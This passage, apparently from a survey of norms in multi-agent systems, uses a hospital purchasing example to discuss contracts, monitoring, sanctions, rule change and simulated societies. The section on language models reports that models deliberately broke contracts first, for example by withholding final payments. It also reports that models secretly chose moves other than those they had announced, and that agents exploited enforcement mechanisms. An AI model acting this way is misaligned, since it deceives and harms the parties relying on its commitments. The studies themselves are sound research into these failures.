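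The word "solely" means that a court can still reject the contract on other grounds, such as fraud. The rules on validity also don't determine whether a late delivery was excusable. A smart contract can therefore be legally valid and still pay the wrong party, and the other party may have to go to court to recover the money.

The parties can settle some of these questions in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for contracts between businesses with UNCITRAL, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

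### Whether language models keep their deals

A binding contract lets the hospital sue if the medicine doesn't arrive, but the hospital would rather receive the medicine. ContractSim tested both how models negotiate agreements and whether they keep them. Sajja and Zimmermann gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with programmed partners. Some partners kept their side of the contract for as long as the model kept its own.

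As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games against such partners. Typically it withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived, which would violate C2 in the hospital's case. It ended up about 6% better off than a programmed customer that complied. As suppliers, the models broke the contract first less often:

| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first |
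|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% |
| Programmed complier | 2.8% |

The models broke contracts about as often with a 95% chance of being able to comply as with a 55% chance, so difficult terms don't explain these results. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped.

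The set-up made breaking a contract attractive. The prompts told the models to maximise their own gain, and a breach carried no penalty beyond the partner's refusal to continue. The parties couldn't talk or renegotiate after signing. When the prompt forbade the models to break the contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, they broke it first in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games. Under these prompts, they earned much less as suppliers than the programmed complier.

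A sentence in the prompt therefore makes a large difference, but the hospital writes only its own agent's prompt. It doesn't know whether the seller told its agent to honour contracts or to make as much money as possible.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports even more broken promises, but its experiment bears less directly on contracts. Nine somewhat older models played one-round games, such as deciding how many fish to take from a shared lake. Each player publicly announced a move and could then secretly choose another. On average, the models chose a different move from the one they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of their written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

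However, the experimenters assigned the announcements. Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too, but a model may well treat a promise differently if it chose to make it. The 56.6% also includes departures that harmed nobody or helped the group.

An agent can also break a promise because it never arranged to keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests whether a model that promises something also makes a software call that would enable it to deliver. The test doesn't compare the details of the call with the promise, so an agent that promised a reminder for Tuesday and set it for Wednesday would pass. To protect itself against a similar failure by the seller's agent, the hospital can ask for the carrier's booking number along with the promise to deliver within 24 hours, and check the delivery date with the carrier.

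## Monitoring, sanctioning and revising the rules

Asking for a booking number protects the hospital against one kind of broken promise. For each of its other norms, the hospital has to choose between preventing violations (regimentation) and responding to them (enforcement).

### Prevention or punishment

Regimentation works even on an agent that has nothing to lose, or that would be gone before anybody noticed a violation. Nobody has to prove who was at fault or collect a fine. It therefore suits norms where a single violation does damage that no sanction can repair, such as a norm against publishing patients' records.

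Haynes, Luck and colleagues, in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, give two reasons for caution about strict control. The owner of a system may lack the resources to watch every agent closely, and can't always prevent harmful actions. Even where strict control is possible, it may make the agents less useful, because they sometimes have to solve problems the designer didn't foresee.

The two methods also fail differently when the norm itself is wrong. If the ordering system blocks an order at night, the order stays blocked until somebody intervenes. Under enforcement, the order goes through, and a manager can decide later whether to sanction the agent. The designer should therefore compare the harm from a violation with the harm from wrongly blocking an action. A wrong block does little harm for most purchases, but for an urgently needed medicine it could do far more harm than exceeding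 the limit by €4,000.

Obligations are hard to regiment, but a designer can sometimes make one a condition of something the agent wants to do. Nobody can force the seller to give the carrier an address, as N5 requires, but the carrier's booking form can reject parcels without one. The hospital's six norms might end up like this:

| Norm | Treatment |
|---|---|
| N1 (pay within 3 days) | Enforce, because the seller can't make the hospital pay |
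| N2 (€10,000 limit) | Regiment in the ordering system, with a deputy on call at night |
| N3 (emergency order) | Alert a person if the agent hasn't ordered after 45 minutes |
| N4 (buyer's identity) | Enforce where possible, because the seller can reveal it outside the system |
| N5 (address for the carrier) | Regiment through the booking form |
| N6 (surcharge) | Add it to the invoice automatically, though the buyer may still refuse to pay |

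### The fish market as an electronic institution

An electronic institution is software that defines roles, permitted messages and norms for agents and applies them while the agents interact. Researchers in Spain modelled an early one on the traditional fish market, where an auctioneer calls out falling prices until somebody bids. In *Competitive Scenarios for Heterogeneous Trading Agents*, Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues divide the market into scenes. Sellers and buyers register in separate scenes, the auction takes place in another, and traders settle their accounts in two more.

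At each price that the auctioneer calls, one of three things can happen:

- If one buyer bids, that buyer gets the fish, provided that its credit covers the price.
- If several buyers bid at once, nobody gets the fish and the auctioneer restarts at a higher price. After a set number of such collisions in a row, the software picks one of the bidders at random.
- If nobody bids, the price falls by a fixed step. When it reaches the seller's minimum, the auctioneer withdraws the fish.

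Traders can reach the market only through an interface that controls who may send which message and when. A buyer's agent can send messages only to ask for admission, to bid or to leave. The market thus regiments the conversation, but it relies on enforcement when buyers bid more than they can afford. In one sample tournament, the fine was 25% of the price and bidding restarted 25% higher. There, a buyer with 1,000 pesetas of credit who bid at 2,000 would pay a fine of 500, and the auctioneer would restart at 2,500. A buyer with only 400 pesetas couldn't pay the fine and would have to leave the auction.

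The software has a record of every buyer's credit, so it could have ignored these bids. A fine, however, gives programmers a reason to make their agents keep track of their own money. This is useful in a competition like the one Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar organised for agents written by students in Lausanne (*Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments*, 2000). A later paper, *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004), presents a system that lets buyers use software agents to bid remotely in several real fish markets at once, while the markets keep their traditional auctions.

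### How AMELI checks a message

The fish market's rules were part of its program. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) separated the rules from the program, so that the same software can run any institution. A designer draws the institution in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, and AMELI reads the resulting file and applies the rules in it.

The file describes each scene as a graph in which the nodes are the stages of a conversation and the arrows are the messages or timeouts that lead from one stage to the next. An arrow can have conditions that depend on what the agents have said so far. The file also sets the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role, and the stages at which they may enter or leave.

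An agent's message then takes the following route:

1. The agent sends the message to its governor, a program that serves this agent alone. The agent has no other channel to the institution.
2. The governor forwards the message to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager checks whether the message matches an arrow from the current stage and meets its conditions.
4. If it does, the scene moves to the next stage, and the recipients get the message through their own governors. Otherwise, the sender's governor reports the failure and the recipients never see the message.

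In one demonstration, a buyer called BIGWire asked for 0 units at €18. This violated a condition in the specification, so AMELI rejected the message. The hospital could write N2 as the same kind of condition, allowing an order above €10,000 only if a manager has given approval earlier in the scene.

The governor uses two rules for obligations. An activation rule adds an obligation when a triggering event occurs. For example, when a buyer accepts an offer, the rule adds an obligation to pay. The activation rule also creates a fulfilment rule for that particular debt, which removes the obligation once the buyer has paid.

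*Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) says that agents can never violate the norms in ISLANDER. This fits the rules about messages better than the obligations, because an AMELI obligation has no deadline of its own. A buyer that never pays violates nothing and keeps a pending obligation forever. To use AMELI for N1, the hospital would have to add the three-day deadline and the consequences of missing it.

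The platform can't make an agent act, either, so a scene can stall when a participant is missing or does nothing, as Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu point out in *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions*. They propose a dispatcher that knows which agents can play which roles, invites those that are free, and creates new ones if necessary. This would help if an order were waiting for one of the hospital's own checking agents, but not if the scene were waiting for a buyer's money. In that case a timeout could move the scene on, but the seller would still be unpaid.

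### From events to findings of violation

Enforcement needs a monitor, a program that uses a stream of events to work out which norms apply and whether agents have complied. Alvarez-Napagao (2015), in *Bringing social reality to Multiagent and Service architectures*, built one from if-then rules that fire as new facts arrive. His test cases included a smart pill dispenser and the video game Grand Theft Auto IV. For the hospital, such a monitor could create a separate instance of N1 each time a pharmacist signs for an order, because the hospital may pay for one order on time and another late. The monitor would mark an instance as fulfilled if payment arrives before the deadline. Otherwise, it would mark the instance as violated and create an instance of N6.

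A finding of late payment therefore rests on the absence of an event, which is risky if the monitor doesn't see everything. If the deadline is 10:00, the bank may have transferred the money at 09:55 but reported it at 10:20. Missing information can make an agent that met its obligation look guilty. It can also hide the violation of a prohibition, for example when the seller gives a journalist the hospital's name by telephone, where the monitor can't observe it.

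When most agents comply, even a small error rate can make many of a monitor's findings wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 payments are late and the monitor flags 19 of them. If it also loses track of 1% of the 980 punctual payments, it will wrongly flag about ten of those as late, so roughly a third of its 29 findings will be wrong. The monitor should therefore have a third verdict, "unknown", for cases where a report of payment may still be on its way, and the buyer should be able to produce a receipt before anyone penalizes it.

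A norm is enforceable only if violations leave a trace that lets the monitor tell them from compliance. Sometimes a designer can create such a trace. The hospital could give each seller a slightly different department name, so that a name appearing in a competitor's mailing list would point to the source of the leak. It could also replace part of N4 with a rule that is easier to check, such as a duty to print the address only on the carrier's label, but a seller could follow that rule and still reveal the hospital's name over the telephone. Where no trace is possible, the best protection is to give the seller less information.

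### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose the hospital gains €100 by paying late and owes the €280 surcharge if the seller detects it. If p is the probability of detection, the expected gain from paying late is

100 − 280p

A purely self-interested agent pays on time only if this is negative, which means that p must exceed 100/280, or about 36%. The same calculation gives the surcharge that would be needed at other rates of detection:

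| Probability of detection | Expected gain from paying late, with a €280 surcharge | Surcharge needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €72 | More than €1,000 |
| 25% | €30 | More than €400 |
| 50% | −€40 | More than €200 |
| 100% | −€180 | More than €100 |

A seller with limited time could therefore check a random 40% of its payments, provided buyers couldn't predict which ones. A surcharge above €1,000 would let the seller check only 10%, but a surcharge that large would do more damage whenever the monitor made a mistake.

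Wrongful charges also weaken the incentive to comply. If the monitor wrongly charges 5% of punctual buyers, paying on time has an expected cost of 0.05 × €280, or €14. The probability of detecting late payment then has to exceed about 41% instead of 36%. If the monitor accused punctual and late buyers equally often, no surcharge, however large, would make buyers pay on time.

The gain also grows with the delay. If borrowing costs the hospital 6% a year, keeping €14,000 is worth about €2.30 a day, so the €100 corresponds to paying about 43 days late. After about 122 days, the gain exceeds €280, so delay pays even if detection is certain. N6 sets a single surcharge, so once the hospital owes it, the hospital has no reason under N6 to hurry. A second charge after another week would give it one.

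These figures hold only if the seller can collect the fine. The fish market could collect fines because buyers had credit with it and had to leave if they couldn't pay. In an open system, an agent may leave without paying its debts and return under another name, so a deposit may deter it more than a large fine that nobody can collect.

A self-interested agent treats a sanction as a price. That may be acceptable for N1, since a seller that receives €280 for a short delay may be content. It isn't acceptable for N4, because the hospital doesn't want to sell its privacy whenever the seller finds the price worth paying.

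### Who punishes, and who pays for it

In a central system, one authority detects violations and imposes sanctions. It can apply the same standard to everyone and spread its costs across all the traders through fees. But as Yan and colleagues point out, a central authority becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems.

Agents can instead sanction each other. For example, a seller might refuse to deal with a hospital that pays late. Suppose this costs the seller €600 in lost profit but makes hospitals pay more punctually, which is worth €50 to each of 20 sellers. The total benefit to the sellers is €1,000, but the one that refuses loses €550 overall. Each seller would rather another seller refused, so late payers may go unpunished.

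One remedy is to oblige particular agents to punish. In an example by Yan and colleagues, an agent called Alice misses a deadline, and another agent, Bob, has two seconds to fine her. If he doesn't, the system removes him. This gives Bob a good reason to act, but the arrangement still relies on a central authority to watch him and carry out the removal. Haynes and colleagues similarly argue that a duty to punish doesn't make up for the lack of an official body with the power to enforce the rules.

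Sanctioning through reputation is cheaper, because reporting a late payment costs a seller almost nothing. If the report leads other sellers to demand payment on delivery, the hospital loses three days of credit on each order, worth about €6.90. Over its next 50 orders it loses about €345, which is more than the surcharge, and nobody has to collect it. The threat works only if the hospital expects to keep trading under the same name. Results from the repeat-partner prompts in ContractSim suggest that language models respond to this expectation too.

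A false report takes just as little effort, though, and a seller that keeps the €280 has a financial reason to report payments as late. Sellers can do much of the detecting, but a neutral party should decide disputed cases. That party can also start with mild sanctions, such as a reminder, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recommended for communities that share a resource. Some recent experiments with language models write such steps into a governance graph, which specifies what happens to an agent after each violation.

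### Castelfranchi's criticism

Castelfranchi criticised computer scientists for trusting rigid formal norms, which he thought give designers an illusion of control. Besides written rules, groups of people rely on informal understandings and on members who watch each other. He wanted designers of artificial societies to make more use of this decentralised control.

Workers who protest by "working to rule" exploit the gap between written rules and real work. They follow every instruction to the letter, and the work slows down or stops. The buyer agent could likewise obey N2 at three in the morning and order nothing. Its record would show full compliance with the spending limit while the ward ran out of medicine.

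Some designs answer part of this criticism by permitting justified violations. Yan and colleagues describe one architecture that punishes every violation. Their own programming language, NPL(s), instead separates sanctions from norms and gives each sanction its own conditions. Alice's fine, for example, applies only if she isn't in an emergency. The hospital could write a similar rule that suspends the buyer agent for violating N2 unless the ward had less than a day's supply.

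An excuse of this kind lets the agent keep its purchasing rights, but the violation stays on record and a manager can still ask why the agent didn't call the deputy. If N2 itself contained an exception for this case, the agent would have done nothing wrong.

Designers can also test whether an organisation can still reach its goals when some agents violate its norms. Alechina and colleagues describe OPERA, a framework for modelling organisations in logic, which supports this test. A hospital would fail the test if it could keep its wards supplied only when every agent obeyed every rule.

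But the excuses are formal rules too, so the designer has to foresee each one, as with smart contracts. This is the limitation that Castelfranchi had in mind. In NPL(s), Alice avoids the fine only if the system has a record of her emergency, and if she can create that record herself, she can excuse any violation. These designs make norms less rigid, but the hospital still needs a person with the authority to accept an excuse that nobody has written down.

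### Repeal and annulment

If a manager keeps accepting the same excuse, somebody should probably change the rule. Lawyers distinguish two ways of withdrawing one. A repeal removes a rule for the future, while an annulment also removes its past effects, as if the rule had never existed. Suppose the issuer of N6 withdraws the surcharge on 1 June:

| Buyer | After a repeal | After an annulment |
|---|---|---|
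| Paid late in April and has paid the surcharge | Gets no refund | Gets a refund |
| Paid late in May and still owes the surcharge | Still owes it | Owes nothing |
| Pays late in July | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

The issuer can soften a repeal by waiving unpaid surcharges, but it should do so explicitly. Neither method affects C3, the hospital's separate commitment to a particular seller, which only that seller can waive.

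AMELI implements obligations with activation rules and fulfilment rules. Deleting only the activation rule for a surcharge amounts to a repeal, because no new debts arise but the fulfilment rules for old ones remain. To annul the surcharge, a programmer must also delete those fulfilment rules, find everyone who has already paid, and undo any sanctions for non-payment. This is possible only if the system has kept a full record of events.

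Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo modelled repeal and annulment in defeasible logic. A system that allows annulment must track both the time a question is about and the version of the rules used to answer it. For example, if a rule imposing a surcharge for late payment is annulled after May, a buyer who paid late in May owed the surcharge under the old version of the rules but owed nothing under the new one. The new version determines who gets a refund, but the old one shows that a seller who demanded the surcharge in May acted properly.

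Annulling a permission is more dangerous. If the board annulled a manager's standing approval for emergency orders, every order the buyer agent had placed under that approval would become a violation, even though the agent had followed the rules at the time. Many legal systems forbid punishing people for acts that were lawful when they committed them. A designer can follow the same principle by letting annulments cancel past violations but never create them.

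### Who may change the rules

Haynes and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that people in a society with only informal norms are unsure what the norms are, can't change them deliberately, and punish violations haphazardly. A legal system adds a rule for each problem. One identifies the valid norms, another specifies how they can change, and a third gives somebody the power to judge violations. A group of software agents needs all three, and the rule of change is probably the easiest to forget, because at first the programmer changes the norms by editing a file.

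King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, formalises rules of change as constitutive norms. A parliament's vote, for example, counts as enacting a law. He separates limits on what rule-makers can do from limits on what they should do. If the head of the pharmacy announced a new spending limit of €20,000 without having the power to set one, N2 would not change. If the board, which has that power, adopted a rule that broke data protection law, the rule would take effect but violate a higher one. For the second kind of case, King developed a program that looks for the smallest set of changes that would make the lower rules comply, so that they stay close to what the rule-makers intended.

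Changing the rules of change can cause problems, particularly if the new rules apply to the past. Suppose a single manager may change the hospital's rules, and on 1 June she decides that every rule change since January has needed two signatures. If her rule is valid, her own decision needed a second signature, so the rule isn't valid. If it isn't valid, one signature was enough, so it is valid. King's framework is meant to determine when a change is legal even though changes alter the conditions for other changes. The hospital can avoid this puzzle by applying new rules of change only to later decisions.

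Evidence from the running system can help people make these decisions. Yan and colleagues describe a model of enforcement in which one component checks whether past sanctions changed agents' behaviour, and another uses this history to update the norms and sanctions. For instance, if surcharges made no difference to late payments, the second component might raise the surcharges or require payment on delivery instead.

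The hospital should let its buyer agent suggest rule changes but not make them. An agent built on a language model could easily write a well-formed amendment raising its own spending limit to €15,000, and might have a good argument for it after a few nights of low stock. The ordering system should apply the new limit only after checking that the board has signed the amendment.

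## Testing for social order in simulated societies

Before the board signs an amendment, it should ideally know what the new rule will do. Researchers have studied the effects of rules in simulated societies, where simple programs interact thousands of times under one set of rules and then under another. The experiments below test the general claim that norms bring about a desirable social order, though none of them concerns purchasing.

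### What a test has to measure

Suppose a designer simulates a market of hospitals and sellers to find out whether N1 and N6, the payment deadline and the surcharge, do any good. She should run the same agents with and without the two norms, many times each because chance affects every run, and record five things:

| Measure | In the simulated market | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Share of payments that arrive after three days | Counting late payments without noticing that trade has shrunk |
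| Welfare | What all the agents gain in total, after costs | Treating the surcharge as a loss, although it only moves money from buyer to seller |
| Fairness | How the agents share the gains | Reporting an average that hides a few hospitals without medicine |
| Stability | How long the pattern lasts, including when new agents arrive or supplies run short | Stopping the simulation too early |
| Cost of enforcement | What the agents spend on monitoring, punishing and appeals | Leaving it out of welfare |

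The runs without norms matter because the agents might have paid on time anyway. If 90% of payments are on time with the norms and 88% without them, the norms have had little effect.

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, set three similar criteria for groups that share a resource. Members should mostly comply, the outcome should satisfy them by some measure such as fairness or efficiency, and the arrangement should last. They consider durability more important than the best possible distribution, because an agent that takes as much as it can now may find nothing left later.

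### Axelrod's norms game

The best-known experiment, in Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), tests whether a group can restrain its members without a central authority. Axelrod uses "norm" for a pattern of behaviour, not an explicit rule. He defines a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish them when they don't.

In his game, each of 20 players gets four chances per generation to "defect", for example by cheating in an exam. A defection earns the player 3 points and takes 1 point from every other player. Each chance has a known probability S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given player will see the defection. A player who sees a defection can punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

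A player's strategy consists of its boldness and its vengefulness, each set at one of eight levels from 0 to 1. A player defects whenever S, the chance of being seen, is below its boldness, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Axelrod follows one player, Lee, with a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7. Lee gained 3 points by defecting once but lost 9 when another player punished him. He lost another 36 points because the others defected 36 times, and 18 more by punishing nine of those defections. He finished the generation with a score of −60.

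The program then creates the next generation. Players who scored at least one standard deviation above the average get two copies, those at least one standard deviation below get none, and the rest get one. Small random changes, or mutations, introduce new strategies. Successful strategies therefore become more common without Axelrod's players ever calculating what is best for them.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations. Two runs ended with bold players who hardly ever punished, and two with little boldness and little vengefulness. Only one produced something like a norm, with almost no boldness and moderate vengefulness. The changes between generations explain why. At first many players punish, so bold players do badly and become rare. Then the vengeful players do worse than the rest, because punishing lowers their own scores without benefiting them. Once few vengeful players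 are left, defecting becomes advantageous again.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. The punished player again loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. This time all five runs ended with high vengefulness and little boldness.

This incentive is strong when everybody is fully vengeful. If a player lets a defector off, each of the 18 remaining players has probability S of seeing this and taking 9 points from that player, for an expected loss of 162S. Punishing the defector would have lost the player only 2 points, so punishing is the better choice whenever S is above 2/162, or about 1.2%.

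The result depends on an assumption Axelrod called critical, that a single number determines how readily a player punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish them. If the two could vary separately, players could save points by no longer punishing those who let defectors off, and later by no longer punishing defectors either. Axelrod guessed that people's anger at the two offences is linked, but he described metanorms as speculative until someone checked this.

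### The same game over a million generations

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) reimplemented the game from Axelrod's description and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Like Axelrod, they found that the version with metanorms had produced a norm in almost every run after 100 generations. But the norm usually collapsed as the runs continued.

The norm is vulnerable because players rarely defect once it is in place. A defector gains 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others, which puts it 4 points ahead of them. Let S be the chance that any given player sees the defection. If all 19 others are fully vengeful, the defector can expect to lose 171S, while each of them loses 2S by punishing it, so punishment sets it back 169S relative to them. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. If boldness falls below that level,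 the few remaining defections are so hard to see that nobody is likely to catch a player who leaves one unpunished. Lenient players then do better than vengeful ones, and the norm collapses.

Chance can have the same effect. While nobody defects, vengeful and lenient players score the same, so average vengefulness drifts at random. By the time somebody defects, too few players may be willing to punish.

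Galan and Izquierdo also changed the settings one at a time:

- They made the penalties for leniency, and the cost of imposing them, a tenth as large. The norm collapsed quickly. Punishing a defector now pays only if S is above about 12%, and players hardly ever defect at that risk.
- They raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10. The norm held in almost all runs. Players now defect at risks of up to 6.5%, so others often catch those who let a defection pass.
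- They made mutations ten times rarer. The norm collapsed sooner, because vengefulness had longer to drift between mutations.
- They tried three other ways of favouring successful players. In one of them, the program repeatedly picks two players at random and copies the one with the higher score. With this method, the norm almost certainly collapses in the long run.

Galan and Izquierdo think that the milder penalties are more realistic, and they seem right. In Axelrod's version, a player could lose up to 3,078 points in a round for failing to punish, whereas defecting earns 3. People may complain about a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom complain about those who said nothing to him.

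Axelrod also concluded that the norm needs enough vengeful players at the start. This holds only for a while, because mutation can eventually turn any population into any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutation, a population whose members all shared one strategy would never change again, so the starting point would matter permanently.

Results from a million generations may be irrelevant to a purchasing system whose owner revises the rules every year. Galan and Izquierdo accept that real societies change too much for some long-run results to apply, but nobody knows how much real time a generation represents, and with milder penalties the norm collapses early anyway. They don't blame Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for such tests in 1986. His first result, that punishment unravels when punishing others leaves the punishers worse off, held up well in the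 re-implementation, but the metanorm is a much less dependable remedy than his five runs suggested.

### Ostrom's principles in a simulated reservoir

The players in Axelrod's game have no written rules, no officials and no procedure for changing anything. Ostrom studied communities that had all three and managed shared resources for a long time. She identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted, and Pitt and colleagues wrote six of them in the event calculus:

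1. It is clear who may use the resource.
2. The rules for using it fit local conditions.
3. The people affected by the rules help to choose and change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions start mild and increase with repeated violations.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

They then simulated a reservoir that holds 10,000 units of water, with 100 members and 20 outsiders. On average, a member asks for 50 units in nine steps out of ten, so the members together want about 4,500 units per step. The inflow changes every 50 steps, and in dry periods it is at most 3,500. If the members take all they want in a dry period, the reservoir empties.

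In the first setting below, every member obeys the rules, but half of the outsiders take water illegally. In the second, half of the members also take up to 20% more than their share, and 5% of members take a wrong amount by mistake. Pitt and colleagues ran each combination 100 times. The last column gives the total water that the agents used, in thousands of units, out of a theoretical maximum of 2,002:

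| Members | Principles | How long the reservoirs lasted | Water used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obey | 1 | All ran dry after about 140 steps | 597 |
| All obey | 1–2 | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| All obey | 1–3 | All lasted to the end | 1,993 |
| Half obey | 1–3 | Four-fifths ran dry before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
| Half obey | 1–4 | Very few ran dry | 1,000 |
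| Half obey | 1–5 | None ran dry | 1,537 |
| Half obey | 1–6 | Very few ran dry | 1,581 |

Monitoring saved most of the reservoirs in the second setting, but without mild sanctions the institution expelled members for their first reported offence. Because honest members made mistakes, it lost far more than the 50 members who were cheating. Under the fifth principle, an offender instead lost access for five steps, then ten, then 15, and was expelled only after that. Many more members stayed, and some of the cheats improved. Appeals kept even more members in but also let off some deliberate cheats, so a few reservoirs ran dry again.

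The largest gain in the table, from 780 to 1,993, came with the third principle, but participation may not be the cause. With this principle, the members vote at every step on whether to ration the water or serve people in order of arrival. Without it, an outside official makes the same choice by the same process, but only every 50 steps, and so reacts too late when a dry period begins. An official who decided at every step might have done as well as the voters, but the experiment doesn't test this.

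Other assumptions helped. The members are programmed to vote for rationing when water is low. Cheats never take more than 20% extra, sanctioned members can decide to comply more, and the monitor never makes a false report. Real enforcers may face cleverer opponents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors. Mechanisms that tracked each agent's reliability and imposed heavier penalties for repeated misbehaviour resisted this exploitation.

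Pitt and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. When all the members obeyed, three principles were enough. The experiments added the principles in only one order, so they can't show that each one is necessary. Pitt and colleagues also leave fairness for later work, and the total water used doesn't show whether a few members got most of it.

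### A pointless rule that helped agents learn

A norm can help only if agents learn to follow it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using programs that learn by trial and error. Eight agents move around a simulated field and earn 4 points for each berry they eat. One kind of berry is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one, any further berries it eats earn only 1 point each. The delay makes it hard for the agent to learn which berry caused the loss.

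The agents can also zap each other with a beam, which normally costs the agent using it 20 points and its target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

- No berry is taboo, so zapping never pays.
- The poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see this itself, and whoever zaps it earns 15 points instead of losing 20.
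- The poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo, with the same consequences.

The agents did better overall with the useful taboo than with none, even counting the points lost to punishment. They learned to avoid the berry much more easily from an immediate loss of 35 points than from a delayed illness. Surprisingly, adding the pointless taboo improved their results further.

Köster and colleagues explain this by the different skills that enforcing and obeying require. Agents enforce every taboo the same way, by recognising a marked agent and aiming the beam at it, but to obey they have to learn which berries to avoid. The taboo on the harmless berry gave them more practice in enforcing. Once they punished reliably, eating the poisonous berry had predictable consequences, so they learned to avoid it sooner. A similar effect may have helped when Galan and Izquierdo raised the temptation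 in Axelrod's game, since agents have no reason to keep punishing if nobody breaks the rules.

The advantage may be temporary. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), reported better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. After that, the pointless taboo presumably just leaves the agents with fewer berries.

The experiment also avoids Axelrod's difficulty. His punishers lose points, while these agents earn 15 for each justified punishment, so none has a reason to leave the work to others. The experimenters also decided which berries were taboo and marked every offender without error, so the agents had to learn only how to use this system. For a designer, this is a reason to give agents practice in enforcement, which simulated violations could provide without a pointless rule.

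Recent experiments apply the idea to language models, where arbitrary rules also help test whether a model can learn a new norm. A model may already know most sensible norms from its training, so complying with them doesn't show that it can learn a new one. *NormGym* (2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm, and *Reading the Room* (2026) uses rules such as replacing "because" with "brimble".

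### Conventions without a legislator

In the berry experiment, somebody had decided what was forbidden. Agents can also arrive at a common rule by themselves, most easily when they all gain from doing the same thing. Suppose cars meet on a narrow road and 60% of them keep right. A car that keeps right avoids a crash in 60% of its encounters, while one that keeps left does so in only 40%. If drivers learn from experience, more of them will keep right, which makes keeping right even safer. This happens without punishment, and the drivers would settle on the left in the same way if most of them started there.

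Rules that require each agent to give something up are harder to establish. In *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008) simulated a park with 100 visitors, half of whom litter. At each step, two visitors meet and see whether the other litters. Some of those who don't litter punish those who do, at a small loss to themselves. A litterer stops after a number of punishments that depends on how stubborn it is. Visitors start with 100 points, and those who fall below 50 switch from littering to not littering, or the reverse.

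With 25% or 50% punishers and a cost of 0.01 points per punishment, everybody eventually stopped littering. With 10%, littering first declined, but the few punishers had to punish so often that they ran out of points and became litterers themselves. In the end everybody littered. The outcome also depended on the cost of punishing. With 25% punishers, the park still ended up clean at a cost of 0.1 points but full of litterers at a cost of 1 or 10. At 0.5, either could happen.

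Information could make up for a shortage of punishers. Savarimuthu and colleagues added a simulated newspaper that reported how dirty the park was. When the litter passed a threshold, visitors who had done nothing began to punish too. With the newspaper, even 10% regular punishers were enough.

Savarimuthu and colleagues conclude that peer punishment works for small offences when the punisher loses little by punishing, and that laws are needed when the punisher would lose more. This agrees with Axelrod's view, but a norm emerges easily in their model because visitors have only two options, half of them behave well from the start, and punishment reliably changes minds. In a market, an agent that loses money when punished may instead decide to hide its violations better.

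Punishment may also work better when agents know what it is for. *Punish and Voice* compares punishment, messages and a combination of the two in a game where players contribute to a common fund, and reports that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a signal of the norm. The simulated agents, however, have a built-in tendency to follow norms that are salient to them. The simulation shows that this tendency could explain what people did in the laboratory, but not whether software without it would respond to the message.

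### Obedience to harmful and wasteful norms

Pitt and colleagues ran another test in which all 100 members of the reservoir obeyed every rule. With the first three principles alone, none of the reservoirs ran dry. When the institution also checked 10% of the members at every step, all of them ran dry before step 150. Each check cost 50 units of water, so ten checks used up 500 units per step to catch members who weren't cheating. Checking 1% of the members did far less damage. When half the members cheated, frequent checks were worth the cost:

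| Checks on members | Water used, all obey | Water used, half cheat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,987 | 606 |
| 1% per step | 1,829 | 734 |
| 10% per step | 405 | 1,306 |

A designer who looked only at violations would have called the first column a success throughout.

The littering model has a less obvious problem of this kind. A visitor gains 0.5 points by littering and loses 0.5 by not littering, and each litterer takes 0.01 points from every visitor. If all 100 visitors litter, each gains 0.5 and loses 1, for a net −0.5. If nobody litters, each also gets −0.5. On these payoffs, the clean park is no better than the dirty one, and its visitors have also lost points through the punishments. Savarimuthu and colleagues present the norm as benefiting society, which it probably would in a real park, but their simulation measures only whether the norm takes hold.

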